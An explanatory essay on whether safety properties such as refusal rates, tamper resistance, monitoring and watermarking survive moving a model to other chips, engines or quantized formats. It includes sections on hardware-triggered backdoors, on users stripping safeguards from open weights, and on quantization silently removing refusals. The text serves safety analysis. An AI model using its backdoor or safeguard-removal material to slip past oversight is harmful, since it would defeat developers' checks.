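# Does a model's implementation substrate matter for tamper resistance, monitoring and other safety properties?

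## What a substrate is and which safety properties could depend on it

The substrate of an AI model is everything that implements the abstract function the model computes: the format of its numbers, the low-level software that multiplies them, the chip, the memory, and the serving system that passes text to and from the model. Developers can change any of these without retraining the model. They can move it to another maker's chips, store it at lower precision, or release it for download, letting others run it on whatever machines they have. Running or rebuilding a model on a different substrate, exactly or approximately, is called reimplementation. Developers often test a model's safety on one substrate while people use it on several, so it matters which of the tested properties still hold on the others.

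Such moves are routine. Anthropic serves its Claude models on three families of chips: Amazon's Trainium, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs (InfoQ, 2025). Open-weight models spread much more widely because anyone can download and run them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which has over 3 million downloads a month. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the most capable open models trailed the best closed ones by only four to seven months in cyber capabilities, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

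### How a model turns weights into text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software splits the input text into tokens and replaces each with a list of numbers, which the model passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies these lists by weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, and applies some other simple operations. One of these, called attention, mixes information between tokens. The intermediate numbers are called activations. The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit, for how well it would continue the text.

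A piece of code outside the weights, the sampler, then picks the next token. It usually converts the logits z into probabilities with the formula

p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

and draws one token at random according to them. T is the "temperature": near zero, the sampler almost always takes the top-scoring token, and higher values spread the choice more widely. The chosen token joins the input and the whole process runs again. So a model, strictly speaking, computes a probability for each possible next token, and any particular reply also depends on the draw.

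Several levels of engineering implement that function. The weights and the architecture (the arrangement of layers) define it. The number format sets how many bits store each weight, commonly 16 or fewer. Kernels are small programs that carry out the multiplications in a particular order on a given chip. The chip runs them and holds the weights and activations in its memory. The serving system around all this receives requests, runs the sampler, and often filters or logs what passes through.

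Three ways of altering a model come up often in discussions of safety. Quantization uses fewer bits to store the model's numbers or compute with them, which saves memory and time but rounds the numbers more coarsely. A 4-bit format, for example, has only 16 possible values for each stored weight. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, so the student has its own weights. Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities, such as knowledge useful for making weapons.

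### Marr's levels and the MoSSAIC definition

In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr proposed analysing any information-processing system at three levels, which he illustrated with a cash register. At the computational level, the register adds, and the rules of arithmetic describe what it does. At the algorithmic level, it adds in base 10, though binary would give the same totals. At the implementation level, it consists of particular gears. For a language model, the corresponding levels are predicting the next token, the layers and weights that compute the prediction, and the hardware.

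MoSSAIC (Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities) is a research project on safety claims that stop holding when the layers under a system change. Its definition of "substrate" covers both of Marr's lower levels, including the choice of architecture. Most engineering questions need only a narrower definition. Developers usually want to preserve a trained model's architecture and weights, and the open question is what happens when the layers below them change.

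The project's formal definition splits a substrate into four parts:

- The language is the set of expressions that the substrate accepts. For a language model, this means the tokenised input together with the weights.
- The semantics is a map from each expression to an abstract behaviour, such as a probability distribution over next tokens.
- The resources are the available time, memory, energy and numerical precision.
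- The observable interface determines which aspects of the behaviour someone outside can see.

Running a system means encoding an input x into the language, applying the semantics, observing the result through the interface and decoding it. The final output is d(O(⟦e(x)⟧)), where e is the encoding, ⟦ ⟧ the semantics, O the interface and d the decoding.

The interface is the least familiar part of a substrate and matters most for safety. MoSSAIC explains it with a bank transfer. Alice can send Bob €500 through a website, over the telephone or by cheque, and the two balances change identically. A fraud detector that reads only the web log will miss the same fraud committed by telephone. Similarly, an evaluator who reads a model's answers to benchmark prompts uses a different interface from a researcher who reads its activations. A fault can be visible through one interface and invisible through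 the other, even when the model's behaviour is unchanged.

### Two networks that add modulo 59

MoSSAIC's main worked example comes from *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), in which Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained small neural networks to add modulo 59. Sums wrap round as hours do on a clock face, so 58 + 3 gives 2. Two of the networks, one with ordinary attention and one with attention held constant, learned the task but seemed to use different algorithms.

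Both networks place the numbers on a circle, with the number a at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/59 for some whole number k. The network with ordinary attention then adds the two angles, much as one moves the hand of a clock. It gives each candidate answer c the logit

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum when c is the correct sum. Zhong and colleagues call this the Clock. The network with constant attention takes the midpoint of the two points instead, which falls inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only needs to work out which line, or which "pizza slice", the midpoint is in. Its logits are

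|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The extra factor depends on the inputs but not on c, so it scales all candidates' scores equally and the highest stays highest. When a and b are almost opposite each other on the circle, however, the factor is close to zero and all the scores become small. The networks compensate by using several circles in parallel, each with a different value of k.

Someone who sees only their answers cannot tell the Clock and Pizza networks apart, but an experiment on their internals revealed a difference. When Zhong and colleagues reduced each network's representation of its inputs to three circles, the Clock network still got every sum right, while the Pizza network's accuracy fell to 91.4%.

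MoSSAIC proposes a score for the similarity of two substrates, from 0 for no behaviours in common to 1 for exactly the same behaviours. The Clock and the Pizza score 0 if a "behaviour" is the full set of logits, but 1 if it is the final answer. MoSSAIC acknowledges that the distance between two substrates depends on which behaviours are compared, and that the formalism does not specify which to use.

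Later work reinterprets this example. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded the original trained networks and studied whole groups of neurons instead of individual ones. In both networks, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation within a group, and the points formed the filled disc that the Pizza account predicts. They conclude that both networks use the same algorithm and that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) had already found that, despite low-level differences, both networks carry out an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, a classical method for recovering a number from its remainders.

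The reanalysis covers hundreds of learned circuits as well as the original networks, so it is probably the better account of the mechanism. On that account, the example no longer shows two algorithms behind one function. The caveat about comparison holds up better, since the networks give the same answers and share an abstract algorithm but still responded differently when Zhong and colleagues damaged them.

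### Three degrees of sameness

When a company says that it serves "the same model" on two systems, it could mean at least three things.

The strictest standard is that every activation and logit matches bit for bit. Different chips often fail it because they round and add numbers in different ways. Under a slightly looser standard, only the tokens have to match. *DiFR* (2025), a method for verifying that a provider ran the model it promised, distinguishes matching a distribution from matching outputs under a shared random seed. With the seed fixed, the sampler makes the same random draws on both systems, so a verifier can compare the replies token by token.

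A weaker standard asks only for the same output distribution, meaning that both systems give every possible reply the same probability even if individual replies differ. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this into a statistical test for people who can see nothing but a provider's replies. The user collects replies x from the provider and replies y from a trusted copy, and computes a quantity whose square is

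E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)],

where E is an average and k measures how alike two pieces of text are. If replies resemble others from the same source more than they resemble replies from the other source, the result is above zero and the two distributions probably differ. With an average of only ten samples per prompt, the test had a median 77.4% chance of catching the distortions that Gao and colleagues tried. They then applied it to commercial services offering four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of 31 endpoints, 11 served a different distribution from the weights that Meta had released. Providers may quantize a model, fine-tune it (train it a little further) or add a watermark, possibly without telling users.

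Even this standard requires deciding which differences to allow. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that one version of Gao and colleagues' test accepts both 32-bit and 16-bit copies as legitimate references. Without some such allowance, a provider could fail the test for using a number format that most users would consider harmless.

The weakest standard is the same behaviour on a test, such as an equal refusal rate (the share of harmful requests that a model declines) on a fixed list of requests. Two models can each refuse 95 requests out of 100 but fail to refuse a different five. Rare behaviour is a bigger problem, because if a model misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test of 1,000 random prompts will miss it about nine times in ten. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), a study of unofficial services that sell access to well-known models, ran the test from *Model Equality Testing* on four benchmarks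 and similarly warned that passing does not certify that a service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples evaluated.

If two implementations produce identical bits and use the same sampler, they have the same output distribution, and therefore the same expected score on any test. But implementations with the same expected score on a test can have different distributions, and those with the same distribution can produce different bits. This complicates safety claims because most published safety results are test scores.

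### The argument for substrate independence

There is a short and fairly persuasive argument that none of this should matter for alignment, that is, for whether a model acts as its developers and users intend:

1. The function from inputs to outputs fixes whether a model is aligned.
2. Every correct implementation computes that function.
3. So alignment does not depend on the substrate.

The idea behind it comes from the philosophy of mind, where it is called multiple realizability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* traces it to Hilary Putnam, who argued in 1967 against the view that each kind of mental state is identical to some kind of brain state. Mammals, birds and octopuses all seem to feel pain, yet their nervous systems differ greatly. If one kind of mental state can have many physical forms, it cannot be identical to any one of them. Ned Block and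 Jerry Fodor added in 1972 that this is normal for things we define by what they do, such as mousetraps. Polger (2024), in *Multiple Realizability*, gives a modern definition that requires the physical forms to be "relevantly different". Which differences are relevant depends on the safety property in question, so two chips may differ in ways that matter for protecting a model's weights but not for measuring how often it refuses requests.

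The strongest version is due to David Chalmers. Chalmers (2012), in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, a paper written in 1993, starts from what it takes for a physical system to implement a computation. There must be a mapping from the system's physical states to the computation's formal states under which each physical state reliably causes the one that the rules prescribe. This has to hold for every transition in the rules, including those that never happen to occur. Chalmers calls the resulting pattern of cause and effect among a system's parts its causal topology, and calls a property an "organizational invariant" if it survives every change that preserves this pattern. Swapping a neuron for a silicon chip with the same inputs and outputs is one such change. Chalmers argues that beliefs, learning and perception are invariants because their causal roles define them.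 If a model's goals and dispositions are like beliefs in this respect, its alignment survives any faithful reimplementation. (Chalmers extends the claim to conscious experience, which is more contested and which the argument about alignment does not need.)

This version requires more than the same outputs, so it covers fewer cases. Moving a model to another chip can preserve its causal organization at the level of weights and activations, and quantization preserves it approximately. There is no reason to expect distillation to preserve it, because the student learns from the teacher's outputs and can compute them differently.

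If alignment concerns outputs alone, a model's function fixes its alignment almost by definition, because two systems that treat every possible input alike will also refuse alike. But many researchers include how a model arrives at its answers and how it would respond to retraining. Chalmers, too, thinks behaviour is too weak a basis for claims about minds, and cites Block's imagined lookup table, a gigantic list of stored replies that could behave like a thinker without thinking. A more practical example is the addition networks, which gave the same answers until someone cut into them. Two models with the same refusals could likewise lose them after very different amounts of retraining. A model's surroundings matter too. Chalmers makes an exception for knowledge, because a system that knows something stops knowing it if we move it to a place where it is false. Similarly, a model's output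 can be harmless in a chat window and harmful when another program acts on it.

If "correct" means "computes the same function", the premise about correct implementations is true but uninformative, because it gives a user no way to know whether a particular service is correct. If "correct" means what engineers would ordinarily accept, the premise is sometimes false. Anthropic holds its three hardware platforms to what it calls "strict equivalence standards", but InfoQ reported that a hidden compiler bug on one of them affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks in 2025. A compiler translates code into instructions for the chip, and this bug affected the step that selects the highest-scoring tokens. Outputs can also change without a bug. *API-TAIL* cites controlled experiments in which a change of serving software altered a model's outputs although the weights and decoding settings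 stayed fixed.

One sensible response is to adapt David Lewis's reply to Putnam, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes. Lewis held that identity claims are relative to a domain, so pain can be one physical state in humans and another in molluscs without contradiction. Safety claims could similarly be relative to an implementation. "This model refuses 98% of harmful requests" would then be a claim about certain weights in a certain format on a certain serving system, and anyone who changed one of these would need a reason to think the figure still held.

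Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, objects to Chalmers's version as a whole, holding that a computer can simulate the causal structure of cognition but cannot implement it. Such critics often point out that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane. Chalmers accepts this about hurricanes, which need wind and air, but denies that it applies to minds. The dispute matters less here than it may seem, because a refusal consists of text, and a simulated model that withholds dangerous instructions has withheld them. Harnad's objection has much more force against claims that a machine feels something.

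### A model computed by clerks

Suppose that a large office of clerks computes a language model with pen and paper. Ledgers hold the weights, each clerk multiplies and adds according to written rules, and a printed table of random numbers replaces the sampler's random draws. Chalmers describes a similar system whose states are marks on paper that a demon updates. A model with eight billion weights needs roughly sixteen billion multiplications and additions per token, so a million clerks who each finished one every ten seconds, without breaks, would take nearly two days to produce a token.

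If the clerks follow the rules and round as the original chip did, they get the same logits. Given the same random numbers, the model then refuses the same requests in the same words and makes the same mistakes. So far, the argument for substrate independence holds up well.

Most of the other protections that a company might have placed around the model are gone. Nobody reads the conversations for signs of misuse unless the office assigns someone to do it. The activations are on the worksheets, so a clerk could run an activation probe (a small classifier that detects some property from a model's activations), but only if someone adds that step. The weights are in ledgers that anyone with access can copy, not in a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated area that even a machine's operator is not supposed to read. The text carries a watermark, a hidden statistical signal that marks it as AI-written,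 only if the clerks follow the watermarking rule when they choose tokens. They can leave the rule out without changing the ledgers, and the text still reads normally.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model is in much the same position as the head of the office in this example. Casper and colleagues point out that these users can trivially disable filters and other safeguards external to the model, and that developers generally cannot monitor the copies centrally. Developers also cannot recall the copies. When outside testers found that an April 2025 update had made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do this with the copies of gpt-oss-120b that people have already downloaded.

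Casper and colleagues also write that, with enough further training, users can undo any model's safeguards, including those that survive the download. Developers can at most make this laborious. Tamper resistance is how much effort it takes to undo the safeguards, and a refusal rate does not measure it.

### Four places where a safety property can belong

These differences suggest sorting safety properties by the thing to which they belong.

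| The property belongs to | Examples | When it survives reimplementation |
|---|---|---|
| The behaviour | Refusal rate, accuracy, honesty | When the new version computes nearly the same function |
| The weights | Tamper resistance, the thoroughness of unlearning | When the new version keeps the same or nearly the same weights |
| The serving system | Filters, monitoring, watermarking in the sampler, the power to withdraw a model | When the new operator installs it again |
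| The device | Secure enclaves, protection of memory, signed statements about which software is running | When the new hardware has an equivalent feature |

Distillation shows why behaviour and weights need separate rows. A student model may copy its teacher's refusals closely, but its weights are new, so the teacher's tamper resistance is not evidence about the student's.

Some safeguards fall into more than one row. An activation probe depends on the weights, because retraining can change what a pattern of activations means, and on a monitoring hook, the place in the serving software where a monitor reads text or activations. The rows can also affect one another. A memory fault in the device can change a weight, and building a model permanently into a chip's circuits makes the weights part of the device.

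## The same weights on different chips

Copying a model's weights to another kind of chip is one of the mildest changes of substrate, since every weight stays the same. The outputs usually still change slightly, because chips store numbers with a limited number of digits and different chips round at different points in the calculation. The resulting errors are tiny, but occasionally one changes a word, and the rest of the text can then differ too.

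### Why the order of addition matters

Models do their arithmetic in floating-point format, which resembles scientific notation with a fixed number of significant digits. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, illustrates the rounding this requires with three-digit decimals. The exact sum of 1,230 and 23.4 is 1,253.4, but only three digits fit, so the result becomes 1,250. Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions can affect the total, which means floating-point addition is not associative. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In one of the post's demonstrations, eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals, depending on their order.

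Each number that a language model's layer outputs is typically the sum of thousands of products. A GPU splits this sum into pieces, computes them in parallel and adds the partial totals. The kernel determines where the sum is split, and software libraries use different kernels on different chips because the fastest choice varies. In *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) searched for the fastest settings for nine typical matrix multiplications on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. The settings they found were the same on all three GPUs for only three of the nine multiplications. The rounding in these chips' matrix multiplication circuits also differs between generations, and Nvidia has not documented how it works.

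*Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (Möller, Imgrund and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of squaring every number in a 100 by 100 grid, where each number is 0.01, and adding up the squares. The answer should be 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905. Just below 1, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart, so the A100 was off by one step and the H100 by sixteen. The results differed because the chips grouped the terms differently, not because either chip was faulty.

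On paper, a model is a function f(x) of its input. Möller and colleagues write it as f(x; h), where h is the hardware, so one set of weights defines a whole family of nearly identical functions. A classifier's answer is the option with the highest score,

F(x; h) = argmax_i f(x; h)_i,

and nothing guarantees that F(x; h₁) = F(x; h₂) for two devices h₁ and h₂. The same notation suits a language model if h also covers the kernels and the number of requests that the server processes at once.

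### How a rounding error becomes a different word

The effect is easiest to follow at temperature zero, where the sampler always takes the token with the highest logit. Let g be the gap between the two highest logits on one chip, and let Δ be how much that gap shrinks on another. The second token overtakes the first when Δ is larger than g.

Cooper and colleagues measured the gap between the logits of the two most probable tokens, and how much that gap shifts between types of GPU, for three models with three to eight billion parameters. The median gap was between 4 and 19, depending on the model, and even a gap of 4 makes the first token about 55 times as probable as the second. But at about 1% of positions the gap was below 0.1, so the first token was at most about 10% more probable. Changing the type of GPU typically shifted the gap by about 0.06 in BF16, a widely used 16-bit format.

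About half of these shifts favour the token that was already ahead, so Cooper and colleagues estimate the chance of a flip at each token as

p = ½ · P(g < |Δ|),

and the chance that a reply of L tokens changes somewhere as 1 − (1 − p)^L. Suppose that 0.6% of tokens have a gap smaller than the shift, so that p is 0.3%. A reply of 300 tokens then has a 59% chance of changing, and a reply of 1,000 tokens has a 95% chance. The formula typically gave about one and a half times the divergence that they observed, which is fairly close for such a simple model.

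*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of a model favoring different next words in different runs. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. The whole difference may come from rounding one logit by a single step. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of ln(49.75/43.91) ≈ 0.125, which matches the spacing of BF16 numbers between 16 and 32, where the top logits often lie.

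Once two runs differ by one token, each continues from a different text. Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

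### Batch size, precision and type of GPU

The prompt and weights stayed the same in that experiment, so something else must have varied. Thinking Machines Lab disputes a common explanation, which is that a GPU's many cores finish in an unpredictable order and add their results as they arrive. Yuan and colleagues give a version of this explanation, but the lab's evidence against it is persuasive. The same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gives identical bits every time.

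According to the post, the cause is instead batch size, the number of users' requests a server processes together. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts at the end. The order of addition, and therefore the reply, depends on how busy the service is, which users can neither control nor observe.

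Yuan and colleagues ran four models of seven or eight billion parameters at temperature zero in 12 set-ups, which varied the type of GPU (L40S or A100), the number of GPUs (two or four) and the batch size (8, 16 or 32 requests). Some of the largest effects appeared in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Across the set-ups, its accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points, and the length of its replies had a standard deviation of about 9,200 tokens.

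The accuracy figure is less alarming than it looks because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation of the same model's accuracy was 1.04 points, even though over 90% of its replies diverged somewhere. Most of these divergences evidently either didn't affect whether the final answer was right or cancelled each other out.

Precision made the largest difference. BF16 uses 7 bits for a number's significant digits, while the 32-bit format FP32 uses 23. In FP32, only 2.2% of the MATH500 replies diverged. But FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which stores weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each multiplication. LayerCast uses 34% less memory than FP32 and kept divergence below 3.4%.

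Cooper and colleagues later isolated the effect of GPU type by running each model on a single A100, L40S or H100 with identical software. In BF16, between 31% and 100% of problems got a different reply on at least one pair of GPUs, depending on the model and the benchmark. With LayerCast, the figure never exceeded 0.51%, but it did not reach zero everywhere. Their measurements suggest this is because the number of near-ties is proportional to the size of the gap, for gaps below about 0.1. Reducing the noise tenfold therefore reduces the number of flips tenfold, and eliminating flips entirely requires exact numerical agreement.

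### What batch-invariant kernels fix and cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for a given request in the same order regardless of batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab switched to such kernels, all 1,000 replies about Feynman were identical. Matrix multiplication became about 20% slower. Serving 1,000 requests to a smaller model took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 with a better attention kernel. The researchers had made little effort to optimise the code. SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, adopted the approach in the same month (LMSYS, *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training*, 2025).

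These kernels make results reproducible only within one type of GPU. As Cooper and colleagues point out, results can still differ between types because the order of addition can vary. Their system, ReproFuse, fixes the order on every GPU and avoids the matrix circuits with undocumented rounding. The layers it covers gave bit-identical results on all three GPUs, and across 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the reply differed on only one problem. They traced the difference to an attention kernel on the H100 that ReproFuse does not cover. ReproFuse also ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

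All of this hardware comes from Nvidia. Cooper and colleagues say it is still an open problem whether the method would give identical bits on another company's chips. That is the case that matters for a developer who uses GPUs, TPUs and Trainium together.

### Faults and settings

The effects described so far occur when chips and software work as designed, and they only change which of several nearly tied, plausible tokens is chosen. A fault can produce tokens to which the model gave almost no probability. Claude's problems in August and September 2025 were due to faults of this kind.

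Anthropic was running Claude on its three hardware platforms when three bugs overlapped. One was a routing error that affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in its worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ. Another was a wrong setting on TPU servers. It caused Thai or Chinese characters in English replies and syntax errors in code, according to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's account, *a postmortem of three recent issues*. This bug did not affect customers who reached Claude through other companies' platforms. The third was the compiler bug that affected Claude Haiku 3.5, which surfaced when Anthropic deployed new token-selection code on TPUs on 25 August. It affected a shortcut called "approximate top-k", so the sampler could pick tokens badly even if the weights were intact. Anthropic's incident record, *Model output quality* (2025), shows the first problems starting on 5 August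 and the last ending on 5 September.

Anthropic said the bugs produced "different symptoms on different platforms at different rates", so users' complaints did not point to a single cause. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the company's explanation that its own evaluations missed the problem partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. These accounts concern quality and give no figures for refusals. But if standard tests can miss stray Thai characters, a safety test that reports only an average could miss a fault of similar size.

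Faults and rounding noise need different remedies. One way to tell them apart is to run the same test in higher precision, because noise then shrinks and most faults should not. Other problems can also be mistaken for hardware effects. Cooper and colleagues found that one model's prompt template included the current date. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts that should have given matching replies gave different ones, which looked just like a difference between GPUs.

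Default settings are another source of confusion. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five models on five inference engines, the programs that load a model and generate its text. They used the same weights, an H100, temperature zero and one request at a time. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems on the reference software and scored within 0.3 points of that on three of the engines, but it solved only 61.9% on a fourth, Ollama. Pape and colleagues attribute such differences partly to rounding and partly to the engines' defaults for processing logits, the scores used to choose each token. A default seems the likelier cause of Ollama's lower score, because three engines agreed so closely. Their survey of 35,000 machine-learning papers found that researchers rarely report which engine they used.

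### Does refusal change?

Few studies measure refusal directly. Yuan, Cooper and their colleagues studied rounding using mathematics, science and coding questions. Two papers from 2026 include safety tests, one with different batch sizes and one with different engines, but neither compares refusal rates between chips.

Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, gave three small models the same prompts in batches of 1 to 32, at temperature zero. Some prompts tested safety, mostly with harmful requests, and others tested knowledge and reasoning. The verdict of an automatic scorer changed on 0.51% of the safety prompts and 0.14% of the others, but much of the apparent fragility of refusals was scoring error. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and judged only 17 to be real, since many of the replies were still refusals, worded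 differently. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

A larger comparison of 15 models found no general tendency for safety answers to change more often than others. The share of safety answers that changed ranged from zero to 2.39% across models, and changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. In a further experiment, which varied the other requests in the batch, 28 of 31 changes were instead towards compliance. That is a small number, and Kadadekar could confirm that requests had shared a batch in only 22.1% of cases, so the result justifies further study but little else.

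The clearest evidence about the cause comes from Kadadekar, who reran 55 cases in which the verdict had changed before. On an H100, 22 of them changed again with standard kernels, and none changed with batch-invariant kernels.

The refusal rate can't change by more than the share of answers that flip. If 0.16% of answers flip, it changes by at most 0.16 percentage points, and by less if some flips cancel out. For comparison, when a model refuses 98% of 1,000 randomly chosen requests, the measured rate has a standard error of about 0.44 points from the choice of requests alone.

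Sampling at an ordinary temperature weakens the effect further. If two tokens are exactly tied, a 0.06 shift in the difference between their logits determines which one appears at temperature zero, but at temperature one it only raises the first token's share of the probability from 50% to about 51.5%. So rounding noise prevents bit-for-bit equality and often token-for-token equality, but it barely changes the output distribution. Yuan and colleagues' results are consistent with this. When they sampled 64 answers to each AIME problem in BF16, the standard deviation of accuracy across set-ups was below 0.9 percentage points for all four models. The noise still affects the activations that a probe reads, and anyone who verifies a reply by recomputing it on another chip has to allow for small differences.

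Changing the inference engine may matter more than changing the chip. Pape and colleagues found that the vulnerability of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to adversarial prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between engines. The same model's mathematics score also fell sharply on Ollama, so default settings are at least as plausible an explanation as rounding. Either way, a refusal rate measured on one engine would be a poor guide for a developer using another.

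On this evidence, a refusal rate measured on one chip should be a good estimate of the rate on another if both systems work properly and use the same settings. A single answer is a much less reliable guide, since a model may refuse a borderline request in testing but answer it in full once deployed. The estimate is also an extrapolation, because Kadadekar's batch tests used mainly small models at temperature zero, and large models spread over many chips could behave differently.

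### Models that depend on the GPU by design

Switching chips can accidentally flip a model's answer when its top two scores are nearly tied. Möller and colleagues caused such flips deliberately by building image classifiers whose answer to a chosen input depends on the GPU that runs them.

The most effective defence Möller and colleagues tested was further training on a small amount of clean data. After one step, the backdoor still worked in 6% of cases for one type of classifier and in less than 1% for the two others. After three steps, it was below 1% for all of them. Adding enough noise to the input also helped, at some risk to accuracy. Changing the batch size worked on some combinations of model and GPU but did almost nothing on others. Running 32-bit models at mixed precision still left 10% to 25% of the backdoors active. Higher precision, which is very effective against accidental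 flips, did not reliably protect against backdoors. They therefore recommend that anyone who deploys a third party's model should train it a little further first, instead of relying on incidental differences between systems to break a backdoor.

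## Quantization and safety behaviour

Quantization changes nearly all of a model's weights, whereas moving the model to another chip changes none of them. A 4-bit copy of a model takes up about a quarter as much memory as the 16-bit original and is almost as capable. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, notes that most chat models on phones and laptops are 4-bit copies, often made by third parties. People usually check that such a copy is still capable, but assume that it still refuses what the original refused.

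### Rounding weights to a grid

Post-training quantization takes a finished model and moves each weight to a nearby point on a grid. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, write the simplest version as

Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1).

N is the number of bits, max|w| is the size of the largest weight in the group, and Δ is the step between neighbouring grid points. If the largest weight is 0.8, the step is 0.8/8 = 0.1 at 4 bits and 0.8/128 = 0.00625 at 8 bits, sixteen times finer. A weight of 0.32 rounds to 0.3 at 4 bits and to 0.31875 at 8 bits.

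One unusually large weight stretches the grid for all the weights that share it. Software therefore divides the weights into small groups, each with its own grid. In the 4-bit format that Kaya mainly tested, 64 weights share a grid, and storing the details of the grid brings the total to 4.5 bits per weight. Groups of 32 fit the weights more closely but use 5 bits per weight.

People who run models themselves commonly use three families of formats. One is GGUF, the file format of llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers. Its versions range from Q8_0 down to Q2_K, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. The basic versions round each block of weights without using any text to calibrate the rounding.

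GPTQ and AWQ, which people mostly use at 4 bits, run sample text, called calibration data, through the model to find which errors matter most. GPTQ works layer by layer, rounding some weights and then adjusting others to offset the error. AWQ identifies the weights that matter most for the model's activations and rescales them before rounding so that they lose less precision. Some other methods retrain the model during quantization, or round its activations as well as its weights.

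### An audit of 51 versions

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, June 2026) tested whether a quantized copy of a model that keeps its quality also keeps its refusals. It covered six models with up to about seven billion parameters, in 51 combinations of model and format. Six of these were baselines, one per model, and the other 45 were quantized (34 in GGUF formats, five with AWQ and six with GPTQ). Each version answered up to 735 quality prompts and 468 safety prompts.

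Kadadekar called a version a "hidden danger" if its quality score was at most two points below the baseline while its refusal rate had fallen by at least ten points. Nine versions met this definition, and another missed it only because its quality fell by slightly more than two points.

| Model | Format | Change in quality score (points) | Change in refusal rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.49 | −68.18 |
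| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.27 | −61.82 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.21 | −55.45 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.83 | −22.73 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.00 | −20.91 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.46 | −15.91 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Q3_K_S | +0.98 | −13.64 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.26 | −12.27 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Q2_K | +2.39 | −12.27 |
| Mistral 7B (near miss) | Q2_K | −2.12 | −11.36 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ versions are in the table. Two others, both of Qwen2.5 1.5B, declined in both quality and refusal rate, so an ordinary quality check would have caught them. The refusal rate, as judged by an AI model, never changed by more than 2.73 points in GGUF versions with five or more bits or in Q4_K_M, the 4-bit GGUF format. However, one of the six Q4_K_M versions failed Kadadekar's wider safety checks.

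None of the quality measures reliably predicted safety. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and in every pair the two moved together in some models and in opposite directions in others.

Looking inside the models did not help much either. Earlier work found that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Kadadekar compared this direction r in each original with the direction r′ in its AWQ and GPTQ versions, using the cosine of the angle between them,

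cos θ = (r · r′) / (|r| |r′|),

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. It stayed above 0.97 in every version, an angle of at most 14 degrees, even where most refusals had disappeared. The direction alone does not determine how far a given prompt moves the activations along it, so a model can keep the direction and still stop refusing. But Kaya measured that distance too, in other models, and it did not predict behaviour well: several versions shifted about as far as one that had become more compliant, without becoming more compliant themselves.

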